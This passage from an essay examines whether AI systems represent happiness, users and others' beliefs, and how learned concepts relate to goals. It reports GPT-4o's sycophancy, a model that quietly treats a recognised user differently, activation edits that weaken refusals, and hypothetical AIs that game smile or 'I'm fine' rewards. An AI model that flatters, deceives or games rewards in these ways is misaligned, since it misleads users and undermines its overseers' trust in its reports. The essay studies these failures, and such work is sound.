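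Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, compared two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with human ratings. They used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two apart, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. For example, if classifiers separate joy from anger with 95% accuracy but joy from love with only 70%, then joy is closer to love than to anger. They used these distances to draw a map of the emotions.

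The map matched people's ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. It was roughly V-shaped, with neutral text at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. People's ratings have a similar shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense.

However, Choi and Weber built the map only from comments that the models had labelled correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. The map therefore shows how the models arrange emotions when their labels match people's. It mostly leaves out the doubtful cases, where an inspector most needs to know what a model's concept includes.

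### Momentary joy and a life going well

Almost all this evidence is about momentary feelings. Claude's stories were one paragraph long, the Reddit labels described single comments, and the Claude vectors changed from one phrase to the next. A vector that rises when a woman laughs at a joke correctly represents her happiness at that moment, even if she has been unhappy all year.

Anthropic's list of emotions included "satisfied" and "fulfilled", which come closer to a judgement about a person's life. But a character can be satisfied with a meal, and the story instructions asked only for a character who was feeling the emotion. The researchers weren't looking for a concept of a good life, so their not reporting one is no evidence that Claude lacks it.

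One of their tests does go beyond the moment, showing that someone's recent circumstances can affect how the model represents a happy occasion. A user says that they've been married for ten years, that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and that they're throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow. The sentence about the party is identical in both versions, but in the late layers the model's representation of it depended on how the marriage had been going. Just before the reply, "happy" was much higher in the good version. The painkiller test is similar, because the user feels great but is in serious danger. Both results show that Claude takes more than cheerful wording into account. But a troubled marriage or an overdose is only one part of how someone's life is going, and neither test required the model to weigh several parts together.

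In 2025 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested models' predictions about whole lives more directly, though they didn't examine the models' internal representations. They gave four language models written profiles of people from 64 countries and had the models predict each person's self-reported life satisfaction. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the links with income and health, but predicted less accurately than ordinary statistical models and did worse for countries that appear less in their training data.

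Even if a language model predicts life satisfaction very accurately, it might not have a concept of a good life, since a statistical formula can make such predictions from income and health without one. The model was also predicting people's own ratings of their lives, and someone who has learned to expect little may say she is satisfied with a life that most people would want to improve.

A better test would separate how happy a person is in the moment from how well her life is going, as the painkiller prompts separate the dose from the wording. Researchers could write many versions of one scene, such as a resident laughing with her daughter over tea, and change only what the reader knows about the rest of her life. In one version she has close friends and work she is proud of, and in another her family visits once a year and she has given up asking to go outside. If one direction in the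 model's activations tracked people's judgements of her life across new scenes, while the model's representation of "happy" tracked the laughter, the model would have separate concepts for a happy moment and a good life. The researchers would then need to steer the model along that direction and see whether its advice to the daughter changed.

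## How do AI systems represent people?

A care-home robot that can represent happiness also has to keep track of whose happiness it is. Suppose a woman is cheerful because she thinks her daughter is coming at three o'clock. The daughter has called to cancel, but only the robot has received the message. To predict the woman's mood at four o'clock, the robot needs information about her in particular, such as how she handles disappointment. It also needs to represent what she believes about the visit separately from what is true. The robot might have a general category of humans too, which would include the woman and her daughter but not objects such as her radio.

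A system can have one of these representations without the others. For example, a shop's website can store a detailed profile of each customer without any concept of a human. Researchers have mostly studied the three separately, and the evidence on the category "human" is by far the weakest.

### A chat model's picture of its user

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues looked for a chat model's internal representation of its user. They trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using artificial conversations in which each user's attributes were fixed in advance. They then built a dashboard that showed users these predictions and let them change how the model represented them.

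Even very accurate probes are weak evidence that the model has such a picture, because people's words can give away their age or education. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input could predict it:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

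A model may well represent its user, but a probe's accuracy can't establish this unless it is compared with how well the text alone predicts the same trait. Suppose wording alone predicts users' education with a score of 0.9, and the highest possible score is 1. A probe that scores 0.95 has then recovered only half of what the wording leaves unexplained. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on the demographics of a model's users, against a floor calculated from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

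Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 58,000 conversations, just under half of them real chats and the rest prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. After each conversation, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then trained two maps to bring the answers of a second copy of the model, which saw only the question, as close as possible to the first's. One map compressed the first copy's activation into 128 numbers, and the other added those numbers to the second copy's activations. The second copy had no other information about the conversation, so the 128 numbers had to contain the model's representation of the user.

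The team also trained probes the older way, on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on the natural conversations, where probes trained on the 128 numbers scored nearly 0.7. In these conversations, a probe's answer counts as correct if it matches what the model would say about the user, even if the model is wrong.

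In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers flipped the model's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the same size and 13% for a random push. When an edit changed the user's represented income from middle to low, the model suggested cheaper travel. But the edits also flipped answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average, so correcting a resident's age might also change the model's answer about her education.

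Much of a model's picture of a user is the same for every user. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues tested, the user vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers decoded the average vector, they got a middle-income European man with no politics, no strong feelings and no harmful intent, though the models were confident only about the intent. So if a resident says very little and the reading is "neutral", this may be the model's default rather than anything it has learned about her. The options for emotional state were also limited to neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited, with no option for contentment.

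Small hints about a user can change how a model treats them. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of matched conversations, one with hints about the user and one without, and asked for film recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was White changed them in none. When the recommendations clearly changed, they usually changed more if the model's internal activations differed more between the two conversations, with a correlation of up to 0.87, but the correlation was often close to zero when the recommendations hardly changed.

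A model's representation of a user may change with the user's words and still miss what the person is like. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), edits to written profiles of users shifted a model's activations smoothly. But when the researchers grouped 1,500 users by activation, the groups reflected how the profiles were worded and matched the genres those users had reviewed no better than chance.

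### What another person believes

Psychologists use *false-belief* stories to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to language models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk. While she is busy, a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model reads the story, followed by a statement about what is in the jug.

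| Version | Statement | True according to Noor? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It's almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It's oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | It's almond milk | No | Yes |
| Noor misses the swap | It's oat milk | Yes | No |

When Noor sees the swap, a probe that tracks only the facts produces the same outputs as one that tracks her beliefs. Their outputs differ only when she misses the swap.

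Zhu and colleagues fitted probes to a model's *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true. Most did no better than guessing at whether the character believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the most informative heads towards "true for the character, false in fact" and tested two models on questions about what characters believe.

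| Model | Right when the character sees the change | Right when the character misses it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering helped Mistral tell the two versions of each story apart, but it barely changed the share of stories where DeepSeek got both versions right. After steering, DeepSeek got exactly one version right in 61% of stories, as it would if it gave the same answer whether or not the character saw the change. So steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that people are mistaken.

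### Rewording the story

Models can also pass a false-belief test because their training data contains many similar stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Tomer Ullman that used a story about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and thinks it contains chocolate. When Ullman changed the story so that the person would no longer be fooled, for example by making the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate.

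*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that newer models that reason in writing before they answer handle altered stories better. Some of these models wrote that the story was a classic false-belief test. Recognizing the test could be a shortcut, but the paper argues that this wouldn't explain why the models also improved on other kinds of task.

A model may answer correctly even if the representation behind its answer is unstable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt has little effect on models' representations of what is true, but can change their representations of what someone else believes, even when the new wording shouldn't matter. These representations of others' beliefs are more reliable in larger models.

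Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, wrote stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. The stories mentioned more than one colour and the order of the sentences varied at random, so the model couldn't solve them by repeating the only colour or the last one mentioned.

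The researchers found a small part of the activation that held the colour. When they copied it from a story where Anna believes the cup is red into one where she believes it is blue, the model's answer about her belief changed to red. But a part found this way also controlled answers about the cup's real colour almost as well, so it stores a colour without recording whether that colour is real or only what Anna believes. A different part of the activation, at the position of the question, determines which of the two the model reports. An inspector who found only the stored "blue" wouldn't know whether it represented the cup's real colour or Anna's belief about it.

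In some stories the model had to infer a character's belief from what the character had seen, just as the robot must infer what the woman in room 4 believes, knowing that nobody has told her about the call. Changing what the character saw changed the model's answer 99% of the time. These results held in three families of models, which is good evidence that representations of belief can stay stable when order and details change. But Steele and colleagues used only a few sentence patterns, mostly about colours, so they didn't test how stable the representations are when the stories are freely reworded.

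The model may not keep a continuous record of what someone believes. Kamdar (2025) reports in a blog post that probes identified a user's belief with 81.7% accuracy after several turns on other subjects, compared with 57.9% for a method based on the words alone. When Kamdar stopped the model from accessing the earlier message that had revealed the belief, accuracy fell almost to chance. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude similarly seems to recover a character's emotions from earlier text when needed.

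These experiments decoded beliefs but not desires. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science blog that a model must represent both to continue some stories. In one example, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The argument is plausible, but it is based only on what the task seems to require, and the model could instead rely on how such stories usually go.

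### Is there a category for humans?

The robot should distinguish the woman in room 4 from the people in her television drama, her cat and the voice assistant on her bedside table. There is little direct evidence that language models make these distinctions internally.

Claude's emotion vectors don't show whether it has separate categories for real people and fictional characters, because they track the feelings of both characters and the people in a conversation. Steele and colleagues say that the mechanism they found for beliefs also works for fiction. This would help a model separate what is true in a story from what is true in reality, but it doesn't show that the model puts real people and characters in separate categories.

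The closest evidence on humans and AI systems concerns roles in a conversation. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that chat formatting can make a model describe itself as a language model, and that steering can produce the same change. These results are about how a model presents itself and don't show how it represents whoever it is talking to.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered models that were playing a user. Stronger steering generally made the models express their assigned user's traits less clearly, which suggests that their representation of a general "user" role is partly separate from their representation of a specific person. But a user needn't be human, since another program can send messages in that role.

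A better test would keep the words the same and change who they are about. Researchers could write a complaint about a bad night's sleep and attribute it to a woman, a character in a novel or a chatbot, then add similar descriptions of a restless dog. They could fit a probe for "human" on some of these cases and test it on others, such as a recorded voice or a person who writes like a machine. If steering the model towards "human" made it recommend a doctor to the chatbot, that would be evidence that the category affects its behavior.

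### What a system could do for people, or to them

A model's representation of the user can help it give suitable advice, but it can also lead the model to stereotype the user in ways the user can't see. Yan and colleagues removed the direction associated with a demographic hint from three models' activations. This reduced the hint's effect on recommendations at least as well as telling the models to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made the stereotyping worse. The models varied a lot in how well one attribute's influence could be removed without affecting another's.

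A model's representation of the user also affects safety. When Holmov and colleagues changed the user's apparent intent from hostile to harmless, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Judging intent may help a model avoid refusing reasonable requests, but anyone who can edit the model's activations can use that representation to weaken its safeguards.

Commercial models also respond differently depending on who the user is. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same borderline requests under different names. Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character. Its written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in under 1% of trials across the main experiments, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have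 revealed the effect. The experiments measured only behaviour, not how Claude represented the user internally.

The belief experiments tested only whether models could answer questions about what people think. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, argues that a good model of a listener's beliefs would also help an AI system deceive that listener. The robot in room 4 could use its knowledge of what the woman believes to tell her gently about the cancelled visit, in time for her to ring her daughter, or to keep her cheerful until it had finished its rounds.

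## Can a machine learn what happiness is from labelled examples?

Language models formed their representations of happiness and belief as a by-product of learning to predict text. A designer who wants a machine to value happiness might prefer to teach it the concept directly, by showing it many people, each labelled happy or unhappy. Long before current language models existed, two researchers argued about whether this could work.

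### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He thought that laws for robots, like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, would always be ambiguous, and that a clever machine could look for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, by which he meant basic values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others.

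Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness would reinforce the actions that produced it. The more intelligent machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and value those predictions.

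Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, since that would raise the average. He wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

### The molecular smiley faces

Yudkowsky criticised this proposal in a draft book chapter on the risks of AI, which he circulated in 2006. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

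Hibbard (2006) objected in an email to several mailing lists that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and tiny pictures wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he added that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

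Yudkowsky (2006) replied to the email the next day that the machine wouldn't be fooled, because the outcome is foolish only compared with what the programmers wanted. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it doesn't receive the code as instructions to check and hand back if they seem wrong.

He also thought corrections would come too late. While the machine is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, nobody would have reason to label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, their vast number would outweigh its programmers' frowns. This part of the argument assumes the machine keeps learning from whatever its recogniser counts as a smile.

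### Counting the possible concepts

*Magical Categories*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, makes the general argument that many concepts fit any given set of labels. A program can easily tell two images apart by checking whether any pixel differs. Deciding whether a new image counts as a smile is harder, because no pixel records the answer, and an image is a positive example only relative to some concept.

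If a picture has three pixels, each black or white, there are 2³ = 8 possible pictures. A concept sorts each picture into "yes" or "no", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. After a teacher labels five of the pictures, eight concepts still fit the labels. For any unlabelled picture, four of these concepts classify it as "yes" and four as "no", so the labels alone give no reason to expect one answer over the other.

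A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. If any set of these images counts as a concept, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each new label only halves the number of concepts that fit, so a learner with no preference among them would need a label for every possible image. A learner that learns the concept from fewer labels must favour some concepts over others from the start, a preference called its *inductive bias*.

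Wentworth used a similar count to argue that babies must already have good expectations about what a word could refer to. Yudkowsky uses it to warn that a machine's expectations may differ from ours. In his example, the training data contain a few smiles as positive cases, with frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine then becomes superintelligent and meets things that weren't in the data, including factories that build objects molecule by molecule. Two of the ways it could sort them are:

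| New case | What people want | A rival concept |
|---|---|---|
| Human smile | Smile | Smile |
| Molecular smiley face | Not a smile | Smile |
| Frown, cat, galaxy, nanofactory | Not a smile | Not a smile |

Both classifications agree with every label the machine has seen. The correct one is the one that matches what people want, but the machine may arrive at the other, depending on how it learns.

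### Cases that the labels don't settle

Most people would immediately reject the molecular smiley face as an example of a smile. Yudkowsky thinks they do so because they know what they want the machine to do, even if they don't notice using that knowledge. Someone sorting artworks might call the Mona Lisa a smiling face, although she is only paint. What counts as a smile therefore depends on the purpose of the category, and if the purpose is to guide a superintelligence, it depends on a great many of the things people value.

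His other example concerns "human" and "alive". Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Suppose a machine had learned from correctly labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the labellers never had to consider whether someone with so little brain function should count as a living person. The considerations that matter in Schiavo's case didn't affect the labels, so the machine can't recover them from the labels, however well it learns.

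Schiavo's case is a harder problem than the smiley face. A teacher who thought of molecular smiley faces could draw some and label them, and nearly everyone would agree with the labels. But people who knew all the facts still disagreed about Schiavo, so a teacher who labelled her case would be taking a side. Happiness has cases of both kinds. Staff at a care home could easily agree that a photograph of a laughing resident isn't a happy resident. They might disagree about whether a resident was happy if a drug kept her cheerful for the rest of her life but left her indifferent to her daughter.

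A machine that learns from text has more information than one that learns from the Greek pictures. It can use the court rulings, the medical evidence and the arguments on each side to predict what different people would say about a new case. That gives it a good model of the disagreement, but someone still has to decide which view it should act on.

### Wrong concept or wrong target?

The dispute conflates two claims. The first is that a machine trained on Hibbard's examples would learn the wrong concept, such as one that includes molecular smiley faces. The second is that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be the wrong goal for the machine.

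Yudkowsky makes the second claim near the end of his essay, where he supposes that a machine learns to recognise exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it has advanced technology of its own, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and copy those faces.

Hibbard's point about accurate recognisers answers only the first of these claims. A machine that never mistakes a drawing for a person will ignore drawings, but it could still force real people to smile. Hibbard wanted to reward happiness, and he meant faces, voices and body language as evidence of it. So the second claim matters only if the machine learns to value the evidence instead of happiness itself. Using several kinds of evidence makes an accidental mistake less likely, but a machine that could control people's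 faces could probably control their voices and posture too.

Another difficulty is that labels record only what the labeller would call happy. If a resident smiles out of politeness and a nurse labels her happy, a learner with a correct concept of happiness is penalised for judging that she isn't. More labels from the same nurse would reinforce the mistake.

Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine would keep updating its concepts of humans and of their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognised as human would reinforce them. This deals with the worry that a concept learned once and then frozen would become out of date. But the machine's own concept of a human now determines whose agreement counts. Yudkowsky objected that it might mass-produce things that resembled, by its own standards, programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"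 about hydrogen atoms. (Hibbard later worked on goals defined over a machine's model of the world, and whether a machine that understands happiness would care about it is a separate question.)

### Which concepts do networks favour?

Critics reply that the counting argument applies only to learners without a bias. Real neural networks have a bias, and they recognise new faces, tumours and road signs after seeing a tiny fraction of all possible images. If counting predicted their behaviour well, they would do no better than chance on new images.

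Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on a problem small enough to analyse. Each input was a string of seven zeros and ones, giving 128 possible inputs. A hidden rule assigned a zero or a one to each. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training examples perfectly. A learner that picked one of these rules at random was right on about half the test inputs, as the counting argument predicts. The networks did much better than that when the hidden rule was simple, but they did poorly when it was very complex.

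The networks succeeded because they strongly favoured simple rules. With each extra bit needed to describe a rule, the number of possible rules roughly doubles, but the chance that a randomly set network produces any particular one roughly halves. Complex rules therefore don't dominate, even though there are far more of them. When the researchers weakened this bias by increasing the networks' random starting weights, the networks did significantly worse on simple rules, which is good evidence that the bias was responsible.

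The number of possible concepts is no reason to expect a network to learn the wrong concept of happiness. Yudkowsky doesn't quite say that it is, since his essay describes supervised learning as almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. But he then needs another reason to think that a network's bias would favour the wrong concept.

A preference for simple rules might lead a network to learn the wrong concept. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that work only in the training context. Smiling is easier to detect than happiness. If every happy person in the training data is smiling and no unhappy person is, the same preference that helps networks avoid the problem raised by the counting argument may lead them to detect smiles instead of happiness.

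Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of failure with a story about a network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted new photographs from the same collection perfectly but failed in the Army's own tests, because the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days. He says the story may not be true, but controlled experiments have shown the same failure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on restaurant reviews that were filtered so that all the positive ones mentioned ambiance and none of the negative ones did. The model learned to predict that a review was positive if it mentioned ambiance.

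Including a few exceptions in the training data doesn't reliably prevent this. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a network must distinguish water birds from land birds, and most training photographs show the birds against their usual backgrounds. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training got only 57.3% right on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Kumar then altered the training images slightly and looked for those where the network changed its answer, since these were more likely to be the exceptions. Giving them more weight in training raised the score to 80.8%. Researchers who already knew which images were exceptions could reach 85.8%.

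A network that has already learned from human writing has a better chance of learning what happiness is. Claude's representation of fear grew stronger as a painkiller dose became dangerous, even when the user's words stayed cheerful, so it doesn't need labelled faces to learn that people can seem happy in bad circumstances. A current language model can also easily explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. This makes Yudkowsky's first claim much less convincing for such systems than it was in 2006. But if the labels fit both "smiling" and "happy", they still don't determine which one the model would learn to pursue through further training.

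### When the face and the word disagree

HappyFaces is a test built around this ambiguity. Aligned AI, a company co-founded by researcher Stuart Armstrong, described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". A second, unlabelled set includes smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY".

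Aligned AI suggested that an ordinary network trained on the labelled images might learn to read the word, because it is more prominent than the expression. That would be a mistake if the designers wanted an emotion detector, but correct if they wanted a text reader. The labels fit both aims, so no method that uses only the labels can determine which one the designers intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that in such problems, a classifier that relies on the wrong feature can still classify all the training data correctly.

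The benchmark therefore requires two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. A human can then show which one to use by labelling a single image in which the face and the word conflict. The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled images with such a conflict. When the mix rate is lower, an algorithm has less evidence that the expression and the word are separate features.

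A score of 75% means little on test images where half the cases conflict. Two classifiers that both read the word would average 75%, because one would be right every time and the other half the time. Aligned AI's best method scored 92.5% when only a tenth of the unlabelled images conflicted, and averaged about 90% as that share ranged from 0% to 30%.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a later method and test it on other image and text problems of this kind. They train two classifiers that must both fit the labels. The method then finds the unlabelled cases on which the classifiers are most likely to disagree, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those cases only. This can turn a slight initial difference between the classifiers into two separate concepts.

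The method matched or beat earlier ones on these problems, but it requires an estimate of the minimum share of cases in which the concepts conflict. A version that assumed conflict in at least half the cases did poorly when far fewer conflicted. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant. In HappyFaces, for example, both might classify images by the word, but one might reverse its answer whenever the background is dark.

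Labelled examples of happiness can fit many more than two concepts. The labels on a set of care-home mornings, for example, might fit "content", "smiling", "sedated", "compliant" and "looks happy to a nurse" equally well. A reader's comment on the HappyFaces announcement made a similar point, that preparing for every possible split would take more than two classifiers. The method also needs some unlabelled cases to which the concepts would assign different labels. Sedated residents provide such cases today, but molecular smiley faces cannot, because none exist.

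A machine could instead ask people about cases it is unsure about, but this works badly if it has already learned the wrong cue. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a learner misled by a coincidence in its data will be confident about many cases it gets wrong. The learner therefore asks about other cases, where it is unsure but often right, and learns little from the answers. A robot that had learned to recognise smiles would be sure that the woman who smiles out of politeness is happy, so it would not ask about her.

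More varied training is a simpler remedy when designers know what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. When the coin was always at the far right of the level, the agents learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong's group instead kept the coin at the right during training, then had the agent explore new levels without rewards and work out two possible goals. One extra bit of information identified the correct goal, and the agent went back for coins in places where the standard agent got stuck.

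These experiments are mainly about learning the wrong concept, but Armstrong also used the faces to illustrate the danger of pursuing the wrong target. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he imagines an AI system that is rewarded based on the labelled images and then becomes able to change the text on them. If its goal is the word, it can write "HAPPY" on every image without making anyone smile.

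### Rewarding a thumbs-up

OpenAI ran into a related problem in 2025 with ChatGPT, which roughly 500 million people were using each week. It had been training ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which scored answers for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. For an update to the GPT-4o model, it added a signal based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model then flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

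OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including changes to the model's memory of users, had together caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Giving more weight to approval can make training increase flattery, even if nobody's opinion of the answers changes. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

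OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which had also helped to train the model. A care home that rewarded its robot for residents' smiles would have the same problem if it checked the robot's work by counting smiles.

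The case supports Yudkowsky's second claim better than his first. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that GPT-4o had a mistaken concept of happiness, and a model must predict fairly well what people enjoy hearing in order to flatter them. The fault was that OpenAI rewarded approval, which is only a sign that an answer has done someone good. The case is also mild, because ordinary monitoring revealed the problem within days and the model could not prevent OpenAI from withdrawing it.

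To make such training less sensitive to misleading signs, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds *ties*, pairs of equally good answers, to the examples of what people prefer. If one answer in a pair is more flattering but the training data mark the two as equal, the model is less likely to learn that flattery makes an answer better. In experiments where the researchers reversed a misleading correlation, models trained with carefully chosen ties were more accurate than models trained with randomly chosen ones. But the experiments used controlled data in which the researchers knew which feature was misleading, and somebody still has to judge whether two answers are equally good.

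OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch advice that a user likes today but regrets next week. It would be less likely to catch flattery that she never regrets, such as steady reassurance that she was right to stop speaking to her daughter.

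## If a system knows what happiness is, what decides whether it pursues it?

GPT-4o could predict what people enjoy hearing, and OpenAI's rewards helped train it to use that knowledge to flatter them. A care home could make the same mistake if its staff rewarded a robot whenever a resident said "I'm fine" at bedtime. The robot might learn that residents also say this when they're afraid of being a nuisance, and that the staff wanted residents to be content, not just polite. It could know both facts and still spend its evenings making residents feel like a nuisance, because they would then say "I'm fine" and it would be rewarded.

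### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, used this phrase in 2013 to sum up an argument about wishes. In the argument, a man wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and a superintelligent genie leaves him standing in a heap of ashes. The genie understood the wish better than he did and was neither weak nor malicious, but it had a different goal.

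Bensinger was answering people who expected intelligence to solve the problem by itself. One of them, Richard Loosemore, mocked the idea of an AI system clever enough to outwit humanity but stupid enough to think it could "make humans happy" with a dopamine drip while everyone objected. He argued that a system that misunderstood happiness so badly would also misunderstand many other things, including people's attempts to switch it off.

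Bensinger's argument assumes that the system's goal is separate from its world model, so learning more about people improves its predictions without changing its goal. It also assumes that programmers have to set the goal early, while the system is still too weak to help them specify it correctly. They can't just program it to adopt good values once it understands what those are, because the code would already have to specify what counts as good.

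Finally, the system has to keep its goal as it improves itself. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an idealised agent never replaces its goal if it rewrites itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current goal. This is because the agent uses its current goal to judge every possible replacement.

*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes a system whose only objective is to make tiny titanium cubes. It could understand human happiness perfectly and would still make cubes. Loosemore's objection works against a system that tries to make people happy but misunderstands what that means, but not against the cube maker or a robot that collects "I'm fine"s.

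This shows that a system can know what people want without pursuing it, but not how likely that is, which depends on how the system gets its goal.

### Systems without a separate goal

Developers train a language model on human writing and then on assessments of its answers, rather than writing its goal in code. Any goals it has therefore form in the same network as its knowledge.

*The AI is the model* argues that designers would struggle to separate a system's values from its knowledge even if they wanted to. A function that scored every possible history of the world would be too big to build. A usable version would have to rely repeatedly on the system's model of people, since even "Charlie wants to go to the gym" can't be interpreted without concepts of Charlie and gyms. If designers then trained the whole system together, its values and its planning would become intertwined.

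Developers can also use a model's understanding to shape its behaviour. In 2022 Anthropic trained a model partly on AI judgements about which answers better followed a list of written principles.

Bensinger's picture of a separate, fixed goal therefore describes language models poorly. But his conclusion still holds as long as a system can represent something without that representation guiding its choices. In the Gemma experiment on gains and losses, for example, probes could read a signal that didn't reliably change the model's risk-taking.

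### A value function that people can question

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, should make MIRI more optimistic. His argument was about *value identification*, the problem of producing a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. He wasn't claiming that MIRI had expected AI systems never to understand human values.

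A system that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 would usually say whether an outcome was good, and why, in words that people could check. Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse telling an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom flooding the room. Soares treated finding the right objective and getting a system to pursue it as separate tasks, and Barnett claimed substantial progress only on the first.

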